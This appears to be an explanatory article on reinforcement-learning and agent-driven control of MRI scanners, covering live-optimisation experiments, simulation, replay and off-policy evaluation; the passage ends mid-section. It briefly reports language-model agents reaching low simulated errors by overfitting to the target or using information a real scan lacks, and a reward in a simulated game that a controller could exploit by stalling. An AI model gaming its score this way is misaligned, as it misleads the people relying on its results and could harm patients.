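# Training reinforcement-learning controllers on medical scanners during patient scans, and sharing what they learn across fleets

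## Scanners, learned controllers and the proposal to train on patients

Medical scanners such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machines usually make images with settings that people fix in advance. A controller is software that chooses those settings, or the scanner's movements, during the scan. Since at least 2018, researchers have built controllers with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves by trying actions and scoring the results. Nearly all of this learning has taken place in simulations or on stored scans. In *Control of a simulated MRI scanner with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Simon Walker-Samuel of University College London suggested that controllers could one day learn on patients, during an added part of a routine examination, and that many scanners could share what they learned. There is no known report of a hospital doing this.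 The idea extends to X-ray machines and ultrasound robots, but researchers have discussed it most for MRI.

### How an MRI scan works

An MRI scanner holds the patient in a strong, steady magnetic field. The field lines up the magnetic moments of hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, and the tissue gains a small net magnetisation along the field. A short radio pulse tips this magnetisation sideways by an angle called the flip angle. The tipped part rotates and induces a voltage, which is the MRI signal, in receiver coils near the body.

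After a 90° pulse, the sideways part of the magnetisation decays as e^(−t/T2) and the part along the field recovers as 1 − e^(−t/T1), where t is the time since the pulse and T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue. The operator can bring out differences between tissues by changing two delays. *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* defines the repetition time (TR) as the time from one radio pulse to the next, and the echo time (TE) as the time from the pulse to the measurement. If pulses come every 2 seconds, a tissue with a T1 of 1,300 milliseconds recovers 79% of its magnetisation between pulses and a watery fluid with a T1 of 3,000 milliseconds recovers 49%, so the tissue looks brighter at a very short echo time. A longer repetition time gives more signal from both but makes the scan longer.

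A pulse sequence is the timed series of radio pulses and magnetic-field changes that produces the image. *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook* (Tamir, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into radio pulses, gradients, delays and periods of recording. Gradients are extra magnetic fields whose strength varies with position. They make nuclei in different places rotate at different rates, so each recorded value is one sample of the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. Physicists call the space of these samples k-space. In the simplest case, the scanner measures one line of k-space after each radio pulse, and a "phase-encoding" gradient determines which line.

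The centre of k-space carries the overall structure of the image and the outer regions carry fine detail, according to *A Systematic Review and Identification of the Challenges of Deep Learning Techniques*. Reconstruction computes the image from these data. If the scanner has measured every line, an inverse Fourier transform is enough. Leaving lines out saves time (at 2 seconds per line, 32 lines take 64 seconds and four take 8), but the image then contains overlapping ghosts that software must separate using other information.

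Hospitals use ready-made protocols instead of working all this out afresh for each patient. *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams* (Denck, Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual routine, in which a radiologist reads the referral and the patient's history and specifies a protocol, and the technologist selects it on the scanner's computer. A protocol typically contains several pulse sequences with their settings already filled in. In *Inter- and Intra-Scanner Variability of Automated Brain Volumetry*, for instance, one scanner's three-dimensional brain sequence had a repetition time of 8.5 milliseconds, an echo time of 4.6 milliseconds and a flip angle of 8°, and took 2 minutes 34 seconds.

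The routine depends on trained people, who sometimes make the wrong choice. Denck and colleagues cite a count of 140 protocol-related problems in 4,244 examinations over six months at one neuroradiology department. A broader reason to automate, given in *Autonomous magnetic resonance imaging* (Geethanath, Nunes and Nielsen, 2023), is that two-thirds of the world has no access to MRI and that a lack of skilled operators is a major cause.

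### Reinforcement learning on a scanner

A reinforcement-learning controller repeatedly receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. A formula written by the designers turns the result of the action into a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. A controller that always took the action with the best record so far would learn nothing about the others, so training includes exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them.

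In 2023, Terpstra, Verschuren and colleagues in Utrecht built a controller that adjusted one setting, the flip angle, and described it in *Feasibility of automatic patient-specific sequence optimization with deep reinforcement learning*. The state was the image just acquired, together with a memory of earlier ones. The action was a number from −1 to 1, where 1 doubled the flip angle, −1 halved it and 0 left it unchanged. The reward was the relative gain in image quality, (new − old)/old. If the contrast between two tissues rose from 10 to 12, the reward was 0.2, and if it fell from 10 to 8, the reward was −0.2.

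The policy was a neural network. For exploration, the group added random noise to the network's chosen action, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the biggest change the network could make. The flip angle must therefore have varied widely during training, but this did no harm because the training consisted of 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps each. The group then connected the trained network to a real scanner, where it adjusted the flip angle on test objects. In one healthy volunteer, it brought the contrast between muscle and fat to 96% of the best value in four further images. The test-object results were easy to check because a formula gives the best flip angle for those objects.

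### BlochGame

Walker-Samuel's controller had to both collect the data and interpret them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues had already treated scanner control as a game in *AUTOmated pulse SEQuence generation (AUTOSEQ) using Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2018). They scored a learning agent on how closely its simulated signal matched that of a gradient echo, a standard sequence, and the agent arrived at a form of gradient echo.

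BlochGame takes its name from the Bloch equations, which describe how magnetisation responds to pulses, fields and the passage of time. At the start of each game the program places a square or a circle, 2 to 10 pixels in size, in the middle of a 32 × 32 grid. This is a virtual phantom, a phantom being a test object that takes a patient's place. The object has a T1 of 1,300 and a T2 of 20 milliseconds, and the surroundings, which imitate water, have 3,000 and 2,000. At each step the controller sets the repetition time, the echo time, the flip angle and the line of k-space to measure. The simulator computes that line and makes a rough image from all the lines so far. The controller also outputs a guess, "circle", "square" or "unknown", and earns a reward:

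- correct guess: 100 × e^(−Rt/t_max)
- no guess: 1
- wrong guess: −10

Here t is the time since the game began, t_max is five minutes, and R, which sets how fast the score decays, is 1. A correct guess earns about 90 points after 30 seconds and about 45 after four minutes. The game stops at five minutes with a score of zero.

The learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes in the image and outputs the four settings and the guess. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training shifts the actor towards outputs with higher estimates. Walker-Samuel ran 6 million training games on two graphics cards. At half a minute of scanner time each, they would have taken more than five years on a real scanner. The trained network then named the shape correctly in 99.8% of 10,000 test games, compared with 50% for random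 guessing.

On average, the controller measured four outer lines of k-space before identifying the shape. Outer lines carry the edge information that distinguishes a square from a circle, so the controller did not need to build an image a radiologist could read. It also changed the repetition time, echo time and flip angle from one line to the next, which almost no hospital sequence does. Walker-Samuel leaves open whether this variation served a purpose.

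The accuracy figure is clear enough, but the published account of how the controller reached it is inconsistent. The two games the paper prints in full do not fit the limits and averages in its text. Walker-Samuel's earlier 2019 conference abstract, *Using deep reinforcement learning to actively, adaptively and autonomously control a simulated MRI scanner*, gives the same limits for the three settings below and also gives averages outside those limits.

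| | Stated limits | Averages in the 2023 text | Two printed games (2023) | Averages in the 2019 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition time | 25–2,000 ms | – | 4,510–6,335 ms | 6,500 ms |
| Echo time | 5–20 ms | 5 ms most often | 12–38 ms | 20.5 ms |
| Flip angle | 1–90° | 10° | 6–169° | – |
| Length of game | up to 5 min (2023 text only) | 50 ms | 24 s and 38.7 s | – |

The mean game time of 50 milliseconds cannot be right, because four lines at the shortest permitted repetition time take 100 milliseconds. The training curve points to the longer times. Its maximum reward was about 90, which the formula gives for a correct answer after roughly half a minute, whereas a 50-millisecond game would score almost exactly 100. The controller was probably slow, and the printed limits were probably not the ones in force. It is impossible to tell from the two texts whether the limits are a misprint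 or the program failed to apply them. The difference would matter on a real scanner, because a larger flip angle generally puts more radio power into the body.

The reward is also flawed. The version printed in 2023 gives a point for each step without a guess, but a 25-millisecond step loses less than a hundredth of a point for time. A controller could therefore gain thousands of points by measuring line after line and answering just before the five minutes ran out. The trained controller did not do this, and in the printed games, where each line took five or six seconds, waiting would have lost more points than it gained. In the 2019 version, a step without a guess scored zero, so waiting gained no points.

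### The proposal

Walker-Samuel describes his experiment as far removed from the complexity of a real scanner. He says realistic digital patients would have to replace the squares and circles, and the controller would have to adjust more settings, handle three-dimensional data and run a real machine. If all this succeeded, he writes, scanners might operate without people to program the pulses or interpret the data, and "training could be undertaken within an additional part of the standard clinical protocol". Experience would be shared across fleets of scanners, an approach similar to one that developers of autonomous vehicles have explored.

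The paper's closing sentence combines two separate ideas. The first is to train during patient care, most naturally in an add-on scan, which means extra minutes of scanning after the scanner has acquired the images needed for care. The second is to pool experience across a fleet, meaning many scanners that run related software and exchange data or updates. A single hospital could train a controller on add-on scans without sharing anything, and a manufacturer could train one in a data centre on stored data from hundreds of hospitals without ever trying an untested setting on a patient. Training in add-on scans exposes the patient in the scanner to the risks of trial and error, while sharing can spread one machine's mistake to all the others. The sharing idea came first. Walker-Samuel's 2019 abstract already compares scanners with autonomous vehicles and suggests that several copies of the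 controller could learn faster together, but it doesn't mention training during routine care.

His proposal has a large gap because it does not explain how to score the controller's guesses during patient scans. In BlochGame, the program that draws the shape also scores the guess, but when a patient is in the scanner, nobody yet knows the right diagnosis.

Engineers at Siemens Healthcare had already sought patents on related ideas. The closest match is an application from August 2016, *Medical scanner teaches itself to optimize clinical protocols and image acquisition* (Kluckner and Comaniciu, 2018), which describes a reinforcement-learning model that selects the settings for a patient's scan. Software checks the settings against fixed limits and can discard any that exceed them. After the scan, the operator or examiner accepts or rejects the images, and this decision changes the targets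 that define the model's reward. Decisions can also come from scanners in other hospitals. The application therefore contains both parts of the later proposal, but in a more cautious form, because the model does its random searching in a simulator.

Siemens filed a further patent application in January 2018 that covers the whole visit. In *Method and System for Learning to Obtain Medical Scans of Patients* (Singh, Kirchberg and colleagues, 2020), cameras record the scanner room while radiographers carry out complete examinations. Doctors give feedback on the images, and patients rate the experience. If there are too few recordings, the designers can reconstruct examinations from the scanner's logs. The training is closer to imitation than to trial and error, because the procedure adjusts the network when the action it selects differs from the radiographer's. After installation, the scanner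 continues to adapt to its patients by observing technicians and favouring interactions that patients rated as acceptable. Its actions are mostly steps such as lowering the table, positioning the patient and starting the scan, with little control of the pulse sequence. A third patent, Siemens Healthcare's *Biologically inspired intelligent body scanner*, has the scanner revise its learning model whenever a request fits none of its existing configurations. These documents show that a manufacturer took the idea seriously, but none reports a trial on patients.

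### Four ways to use a learned controller

"A scanner that learns" can mean several things, and the safety questions depend on which one a hospital has in mind.

With a frozen policy, all learning ends before the first patient arrives. The controller may respond to what it measures, so two patients can get different scans, but its rule for choosing stays the same and the hospital can test it beforehand. Most current research on learned MRI acquisition uses frozen policies. In *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition*, Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose which parts of k-space to measure when looking for torn knee cartilage, fluid in the knee or brain abnormalities. They used stored scans that contained all the data and gave the policy only the parts it selected. Some policies received the patient's data as they came in, while others received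 only the number of steps taken and so gave everyone the same sequence of measurements. Using the patient's data brought no consistent advantage, contrary to some earlier reports. This is a reason not to assume that a more adaptive scanner is better, although the study covers only the choice of measurements, since the repetition time, echo time and flip angle of a stored scan can no longer change.

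Within-patient optimisation means searching for better settings during one person's scan and then discarding the result. The Utrecht controller did this with a frozen policy, changing the flip angle from image to image without updating the network. Other groups have run live optimisation loops on volunteers using conventional search methods, with no learned policy. A bad choice makes that person's scan slightly longer or its images slightly worse, but the effect does not carry over to the next patient.

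AI agents that write pulse sequences are a separate development. In *Agentic MR sequence development* (2026) and *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA* (2026), agents revise a sequence's code between simulated or real test scans. This engineering happens before clinical use, and a hospital could run the finished sequence like any other.

Live training on one scanner begins when data from routine patients update the policy. By Tuesday, data from Monday's patients may have changed the controller, so a test of Monday's version no longer fully covers it. Live training can work without exploration on patients. In Kluckner and Comaniciu's design, the scanner always uses the settings that the model currently rates best, and learns only from whether people accept the images. This limits the danger to each patient, but also limits what the scanner can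 learn, because it gets no feedback on settings it never uses. Walker-Samuel does not specify how his controller would explore during the added part of the examination. If it trained there as it did in BlochGame, it would sometimes apply random settings to a person.

In live training across a fleet, data or policy updates from one scanner change how others behave. The main advantage is more exposure to rare cases, since a kind of patient whom a single hospital might see once a year would turn up somewhere in a large fleet every week. But faulty data from one city could then affect a patient's scan in another, at a hospital whose staff never saw the scans that produced the data.

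## Experiments that optimised scans live on a person

Several research groups have let software repeatedly change an MRI scan while a person lay in the scanner. In each experiment, a program proposed a scan, the scanner ran it, a formula scored the result, and the score helped shape the next proposal. These experiments are the nearest precedents for training a controller on patients, and they give a first idea of how long such a loop takes and how much of it people still supervise.

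### MR-double-zero

One of these loops began with test solutions. In 2022, Mueller, Glang and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen tested whether software could find a new kind of image contrast by experimenting on a real scanner, without a simulator or a formula for the physics. They named the system MR-double-zero after MRzero, an earlier program that learned sequences in simulation.

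The target was the concentration of creatine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain. Some of creatine's hydrogen nuclei swap places with those of the surrounding water. A radio pulse tuned to creatine's frequency cancels the magnetisation of these nuclei, and the swapping transfers this loss to the water, lowering its signal. Physicists have known of this effect, called chemical exchange saturation transfer, for decades, but the group withheld it from the software to see whether the loop would rediscover it. The phantom held seven solutions with 0 to 100 millimoles of creatine per litre. The group added agarose and a contrast agent so that T1 and T2 did not indicate the concentration.

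Each pass through the loop had four steps:

1. An optimiser chose six numbers: the strength, the frequency and the number of preparatory radio pulses for each of two images.
2. The scanner acquired the two images.
3. A linear regression found the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ for which b₁ × image 1 + b₂ × image 2 + b₃ came closest to the known concentrations.
4. The remaining squared error went back to the optimiser as the score.

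The optimiser was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs no derivatives. It draws trial settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour settings like those that scored best. The method works with noisy scores, so it suits measurements from a real machine.

After 300 passes, the two images gave a good map of creatine concentration, even for a 50-millimole solution that the group had left out of the scoring. One of the chosen frequencies was creatine's own, 1.9 parts per million from that of water. The usual method takes its second image at the same distance on the other side of water. The optimiser arrived at about 4 parts per million instead, with a different pulse strength and duration, and this gave a better result than the usual measure. The 300 passes took about three hours, or 36 seconds each, according to *MR-double-zero*,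 the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' summary of the journal paper, and about four hours according to Mueller and colleagues' conference abstract.

Like the reward in BlochGame, this score depends on knowing the right answer in advance. For a living brain, the group needed a score that the software could compute from the image alone.

*MR-double-zero in vivo* (Mueller, Glang and colleagues, 2023) reports running the loop on one healthy person in a 3-tesla scanner. The optimiser, again CMA-ES, adjusted the flip angle, repetition time and echo time of a gradient-echo sequence to increase the contrast between the brain's grey and white matter. The score was Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. An image scores low when grey and white matter have similar brightness and form one broad hump in its histogram, and high when they separate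 into two humps.

The dip test doesn't need a target image or an outline of the two tissues. It also tolerates movement. When the group rotated a stored head image by up to 15°, the dip score hardly changed, but an ordinary contrast measure tied to fixed tissue outlines changed a lot.

Before the loop's first pass, someone roughly masked out the skull by hand. A program on a separate computer then sent each new sequence to the scanner, which ran it automatically. The only automatic check Mueller and colleagues describe is a set of constraints that ruled out impossible pairs of echo time and repetition time. The team worked in agreement with the local ethics committee.

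The loop made 100 passes of 20 to 70 seconds each and took about 90 minutes. Contrast clearly improved, though more passes might have raised the score further. The group suggested that a search could continue in a second session. They acknowledged that 90 minutes is longer than a typical clinical scan and that scans of people who cannot keep still would need motion correction.

By comparison, the Utrecht controller needed only four further images. Its task was easier, with one setting to adjust instead of three, and it had already trained in simulation. CMA-ES had no prior training and learned only from images of the person in the scanner.

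### Language-model agents at the scanner

An optimiser like CMA-ES can only tune numbers in a sequence that somebody has already written. Moritz Zaiss of University Hospital Erlangen, who had also worked on MR-double-zero, removed this restriction with Weinmüller and colleagues in *Agentic MR method development and MR autoresearch* (2026) by using AI agents. Each agent is a language model that writes code for a sequence and its reconstruction, runs the code, and reads an automatic report on faults such as a wrong echo time or a wrong path through k-space.

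The agents first worked in simulation. Three language models each produced a valid version of a standard fast sequence from a single request. A student with some training in sequence programming took two and a half hours and needed five corrections. The group then held a contest for the best fluid-suppressed brain image from a scan of under ten seconds. The agents could read a shared leaderboard and reuse one another's code. Their best design had a mean error of 0.044 and took 3.1 seconds, while a design by the human experts had an error of 0.167.

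FAU's April 2026 blog post *MR physicist’s last exam pt.II* reported that some early designs had achieved low simulated errors by overfitting to the target image or using information that a real scan would not supply. At that point, the group had not yet shown that any of the agents' sequences worked on a real scanner.

The later version of the study includes that test, on one healthy volunteer at 3 tesla. The agents had to find a faster substitute for an 86-second reference scan that collected its data in six batches, or "shots". The loop ran as follows:

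1. An agent wrote a sequence and a reconstruction program.
2. The sequence had to pass the standard tests of Pulseq, an open file format for MRI sequences.
3. The scanner ran the reference and the new sequence one after the other, with its SAR and nerve-stimulation monitoring switched on.
4. A program reconstructed the images and computed a score that rewarded both closeness to the reference and time saved.
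5. The result went onto the leaderboard for the next attempt.

The local ethics committee had approved the study, and the volunteer had given written consent. Rescanning the reference each time reduced errors from head movement and scanner drift, but the 13 repeats of the 86-second scan took about 19 minutes.

The agents made 13 attempts in about an hour and a half. The best was a three-shot scan of 37 seconds with a mean error of 0.119, compared with 0.195 for the single-shot scan they started from. Two runs of the reference differed by 0.116, so by this measure the shorter scan matched the reference about as well as a repeat of the reference did. The measure is crude, since an average over pixels can miss a local ghost, as Zaiss and colleagues point out. They also scanned only one volunteer, so it is unclear whether the 37-second scan would also be the best for another person.

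One four-shot sequence did worst on the volunteer, with an error of 0.237, which was higher than at the starting point. When the group ran all the sequences through a simulator, this one ranked first, and the sequence that did best on the volunteer ranked sixth. The simulation left out head movement, noise and hardware imperfections, which account for much of the error in a real scan.

Stanford researchers did more of the work themselves. *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA*, a November 2026 abstract, describes two nested loops on a 7-tesla research scanner. In the inner loop, agents write code, run it in a simulator and repair it. In the outer loop, the researchers review the candidates, run the chosen scans, and return the measurements and scanner logs to the agents. The agents write in Siemens's programming environment, so the manufacturer's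 checks on SAR, nerve stimulation, gradients and hardware stay in place.

The group gave the agents two tasks. The first was to measure how far the scanner's real gradients depart from the requested ones, using a published method and a water phantom. This took about four hours, including discussion, debugging and scanning. The second was to speed up the mapping of the radio field from eight transmit channels, which is uneven at 7 tesla. About 12 hours of work, with tests on phantoms and in vivo, shortened the scan from 2.5 minutes to 3 seconds. In separate simulations, the new method also cut a bias in the fluid around the brain from 11% to under 0.5%. The researchers supplied the physical strategies and selected the designs. When they left the agents to read the literature and pursue their own ideas, the agents produced no substantive findings.

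*SmartBloch-Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an even newer system that runs its whole loop in a simulator and prepares files for later use on a scanner.

| | Scanned | Who did what | Checks described | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-double-zero, phantom | Seven creatine solutions | Optimiser set six numbers; scans ran automatically | None | 3–4 hours, 300 passes |
| MR-double-zero, in vivo | One healthy person, 3 T | Optimiser set three numbers; a person drew one mask | Limits on timing; ethics committee | About 90 minutes, 100 passes |
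| Erlangen agents | One healthy person, 3 T | Agents wrote and sent sequences; people set the task and score | Sequence tests; SAR and nerve monitoring; ethics approval and written consent | About 90 minutes, 13 attempts |
| Stanford agents | Phantoms and in vivo scans, 7 T | Agents wrote code; researchers chose designs and ran scans | Manufacturer's checks; researchers' review | About 4 and 12 hours of development |

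### Faster loops

The loops in the table adjust the scan only after a complete image, but others adjust it between radio pulses. *Adaptive Magnetic Resonance*, by Tal, Beracha and Seginer, describes a loop that measured the T2 of N-acetylaspartate, a molecule in nerve cells, in seven healthy volunteers. The signal at echo time TE is PD × e^(−TE/T2), where PD is the signal at an echo time of zero. A single measurement cannot determine both PD and T2, and the most informative echo times depend on the unknown T2.

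The software therefore kept a probability for every combination of T2 and PD. After each measurement s, with noise of standard deviation σ, it updated them by Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−(s − PD × e^(−TE/T2))² / 2σ²)

It then picked the echo time expected to reduce the uncertainty in T2 the most, all within the few seconds before the next pulse. Each scan lasted two minutes, and the group alternated adaptive scans with fixed scans, whose echo times it had optimised in advance for a wide range of T2 values. The adaptive estimates varied 1.69 times less. Random error falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so a fixed scan should need about 1.69², or 2.9, times as many measurements to match them. In practice, the first 40% of the adaptive measurements matched a full fixed scan, a 2.5-fold saving. The journal version, *Adaptive model-based Magnetic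 Resonance* by Beracha, Seginer and Tal, gives the same figure for volunteers and reports phantom results that agree with simulated savings of 1.7 to 3.3 times.

Adapting the scan clearly beat a good fixed scan here, unlike in the k-space study by Puglisi and colleagues. One likely reason is that an exact formula linked the setting to the signal, so the software could calculate which measurement to take next and needed little trial and error.

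Without such a formula, exploration takes up scan time. *Real-time AI integration for MR to detect artifacts* (Gudmundson, Shams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects stray signals from outside the small block of brain being measured. Two trained neural networks score every measurement within the 2-second repetition time. If the score exceeds a threshold, the scanner switches to another arrangement of the gradients that suppress stray signals. There are 48 arrangements, so trying each one once takes at least 96 seconds.

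In healthy volunteers, contamination over the whole session was no lower than with the system switched off, because the system tried worse arrangements as well as better ones during its search. Contamination was significantly lower while the system kept to one arrangement, and the quality of the final data analysis also improved. Similarly, a controller that explores during a patient's scan could produce worse images during the search than the ordinary settings would, and the search helps only if enough time remains to use what it found.

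Starting from expert knowledge can shorten a search. The ultrasound robot in *Robotic Sonographer* (2023) looks for the best place to hold its probe, starting from a map of promising positions based on an expert's demonstrations. A neural network trained on images graded by radiologists scores each view. The designers tested the robot on three bladder phantoms, not on people.

Controllers can respond fast enough to steer a scan while it runs. In *Closed-loop control of k-space sampling via physiologic feedback for cine MRI*, the scanner requested the angle of the next line of k-space from a controller every 8.2 milliseconds while imaging the hearts of four healthy volunteers. The controller's response and the scanner's own preparation had to fit within 2 milliseconds. The controller followed fixed rules and did not learn.

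### Why none of these is live training

The people in the experiments above were research volunteers, not patients having routine scans. None of them needed the images for a diagnosis, and a healthy volunteer can usually lie still for 90 minutes.

The groups also did not update a reinforcement-learning policy from one person to the next. MR-double-zero finds a few values that suit one brain, and its search would start again for the next person. In the adaptive T2 scans, the probabilities describe the tissue being measured, and the rule for choosing echo times never changes. The neural networks that detect stray signals finished training before the scans.

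The agents are a less clear-cut case. Nobody retrained the language models in Erlangen, but each attempt could draw on the code and scores of earlier ones. That record covered a single session with one volunteer. If a hospital kept the record and let agents read it before the next patient's scan, the system's behaviour would change from patient to patient even though its neural network's weights stayed the same. Stanford's agents already keep notes from one design cycle to the next. A rule that covered only weight changes would miss this kind of learning.

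As of December 2026, there is no known trial in which a controller learned scanner settings from a series of patients. Software that acts during clinical types of scan is generally fully trained beforehand. For example, *Fully automated planning for anatomical fetal brain MRI on 0.55T* (2024) describes a network that finds landmarks in the fetal brain and uses them to position the scan. The review *Deep Dive into MRI* (2024) reports that the network worked without delay in nine fetal subjects. *Feasibility of Real-Time AI-Guided Slice-Level Artifact Detection and Selective Reacquisition* (Aviles Verdera, Tomi-Tricot and colleagues, May 2026) presents a related approach that detects spoiled slices during fetal scans and acquires them again.

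The closest experiment with patients varied the tasks they did in the scanner, not the scanner's settings. In *A Bayesian optimization approach for rapidly mapping residual network function in stroke* (Lorenz, Johal and colleagues, 2021), the patients had lost some of their language ability after a stroke. Software searched 21 combinations of mental task and difficulty for those that produced the largest difference in activity between two brain networks. The first four tasks in each run were random. After that, the software favoured tasks whose predicted response was high or very uncertain, so it explored on patients by design. Sherwood, Haydock and colleagues (2026), in *AutoNeuro*, have since released open-source software for experiments of this kind.

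Lorenz and colleagues reset the algorithm before every run, so it kept no data from earlier patients or even from the same patient's first run. They wanted to test whether two independent searches would give similar results, and the resulting profiles were reliable. The healthy participants had similar profiles, but the patients differed so much from one another that the group average did not describe them individually. A controller that reused data from one such patient for the next might therefore have started its search in the wrong place.

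The study also shows that patients may be able to give less time. Each participant was meant to complete two 14-minute runs, but three of the 14 patients recruited became too distressed or tired to finish the second.

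## What can be learned from simulation, stored scans and phantoms

Live training exposes patients to trial and error, so it is justified only if the controller learns something that it could not learn more safely from stored scans, computer simulations or phantoms. How much a controller can learn from these alternatives depends on what it adjusts.

### Replaying stored scans

If a stored scan contains every line of k-space, a program can compute what the scanner would have produced from any selection of those lines. In this method, called replay, the program hides the data and reveals each line when the controller selects it. The visible data are M ⊙ y, where y is the full k-space, M is a grid with ones at the chosen lines and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Replay can try any of the about 10.7 million ways to choose four lines out of 128 without scanning the patient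 again.

In *Active MR k-space Sampling with Reinforcement Learning*, Pineda, Basu and colleagues (2020) trained controllers by replay on 19,878 knee images from fastMRI, New York University's public collection of raw MRI data. Training took 5 million steps, some of which used randomly chosen lines of data. The reward for each new line was how much it improved the image, judged against the image made from all the data. A shortened scan of a real patient never produces that complete image, so replay gives a better reward in this respect than live training could.

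Stored ultrasound scans can also be replayed. For *RAG-RUSS* (Huang, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a robot recorded three-dimensional volumes of the neck arteries of 32 healthy volunteers. The group then moved a virtual probe through each volume and extracted the image a real probe would have shown at each position. They chose this method because safety concerns made it impractical to collect every training movement on the volunteers.

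Replay leaves out some of the physics even when the controller only chooses lines, because it assumes that a line looks the same whatever the scanner measured just before it. On a real scanner, gradients can change only at a limited rate, and switching them induces stray currents that can distort the next measurement. Puglisi and colleagues say both effects should be accounted for before anyone uses their policies on a real scanner.

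### Changing the signal itself

Replay does not work for the repetition time, echo time or flip angle, because these settings change the magnetisation that the scanner measures. In the earlier example, the tissue and the watery fluid have T1 values of 1,300 and 3,000 milliseconds. If the tissue contains 62% as much hydrogen as the fluid, the two look equally bright with 90° pulses every 2 seconds and a very short echo time, because 0.62 × 79% and 1 × 49% are both about 0.49. With pulses every half second, the tissue would be about 29% brighter than the fluid. The stored two-second image shows both as the same grey, so replaying it cannot reveal this difference.

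To predict the new image, a program needs the T1, T2 and hydrogen content of each tissue, and a physical model. The usual model is the Bloch equation for the magnetisation M in a magnetic field B:

dM/dt = γM × B − (Mx/T2, My/T2, (Mz − M0)/T1)

The first term rotates the magnetisation at a rate set by the constant γ. The second returns it to its resting value M0 along the main field. A new flip angle changes B, and a new repetition time changes the delay between pulses. In either case, the program solves the equation again. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) also separates the choice of k-space lines from the design of the other settings. It treats them as complementary problems and describes the Bloch equations as the traditional tool for the second.

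Such simulations can be accurate. *MRzero* (2020), which used Bloch simulation to design whole sequences automatically, reports close agreement between simulated and real measurements. Terpstra and colleagues trained their flip-angle controller on simulated tissues, with T1 values drawn at random from 100 to 2,000 milliseconds and T2 values from 25 to 150 milliseconds. On real phantoms, starting from ten random flip angles, the controller reached on average 98.8% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio and 96.8% of the best contrast within five scans. Training on patients would have added little for this single setting, whose physics is well understood.

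Simplifications in a simulator matter more as the task gets harder. According to Walker-Samuel, for instance, BlochGame treats each radio pulse as an instantaneous rotation followed by 2 milliseconds without a pulse. A real pulse takes time, and its strength varies across the body.

Simulation can also provide data that no patient could. In *MASC* (2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues trained a policy to choose k-space lines when scanning people with metal hip implants, which distort the magnetic field and leave streaks and holes in the image. Ideally, the reward would compare the distorted image with one of the same hip without the implant. To produce such pairs, the group built digital bodies from the CT scans of 200 people and simulated each one with and without a virtual cobalt-chromium hip. All the distortions in the tests were also simulated, including those added to real knee scans from fastMRI,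 so it is not yet known how the policy performs on someone with a real implant.

### Settings the old protocol never used

Hospitals hold large archives of scans made with ordinary protocols, and it is tempting to use them to judge a new policy. Off-policy evaluation attempts this. It estimates how well one policy would have performed from records made under another. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyse the most common method, importance sampling, which estimates the average reward of a new policy π as

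R̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

The sum runs over n past scans. For scan i, xᵢ describes the patient, aᵢ is the setting used and rᵢ is the reward. π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old policy would choose that setting for that patient, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the same probability under the new policy.

Suppose a hospital scanned 100 people and picked each person's flip angle at random, with an 80% chance of 10° and a 20% chance of 20°. Quality averaged 0.5 for the 80 scans at 10° and 0.7 for the 20 scans at 20°. To evaluate a policy that always uses 20°, the formula gives the 10° scans a weight of 0/0.8 = 0 and the 20° scans a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 20 × 5 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.7, which correctly matches the average quality at 20°.

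If the hospital had instead used 10° for everyone, as a fixed protocol would, every scan would get a weight of zero, and the estimate for the 20° policy would be zero however good its images would have been. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the size of this error equals the expected reward from the actions that the old policy never took. More records of the same kind do not reduce the error.

The error can also make a bad policy look good. If the designers write the reward as a penalty between −1 and 0, the formula in effect gives every untried action a perfect score of 0. In an example from the same paper, a good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time and each incurs a penalty of one full point, the estimate misses 0.6 points of penalty and both policies score −0.1. On a scanner, the settings with no safety record could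 therefore get the highest estimates.

Long sequences of choices are also a problem. If the old policy had picked one of two options at random at each of ten steps, only one scan in 1,024 would match a given new sequence, and that scan would carry a weight of 1,024. The estimate would depend on a few scans. The method also needs the probability of each past choice, which hospital archives don't normally record.

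One partial remedy is the estimator in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022), which can use data from some fixed rules, provided that the rule switches between actions for nearly identical cases. If a hospital changed the flip angle at a body weight of 90 kilograms, patients of 89 and 91 kilograms would allow a comparison, but only of those two angles and only near that weight. Sachdeva and colleagues considered banning untried actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and restricting the choice to policies that rarely use them. They found the last particularly effective. For a scanner, a Bloch simulation could predict the rewards, but the predictions would be only as accurate as the simulation.

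Otherwise, somebody has to try the setting. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) discusses supplementing old records with new trials. The trials need planning, because extra data help only if they cover actions the new policy might take. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the data contain only actions the new policy would never choose. The estimate is then always zero, so it never varies but gives no information about the new policy.

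### Does the controller need to respond to the patient?

One argument for live training is that patients differ and a controller should learn to respond to them. Researchers can test this for the choice of k-space lines by replaying stored scans, but their results conflict.

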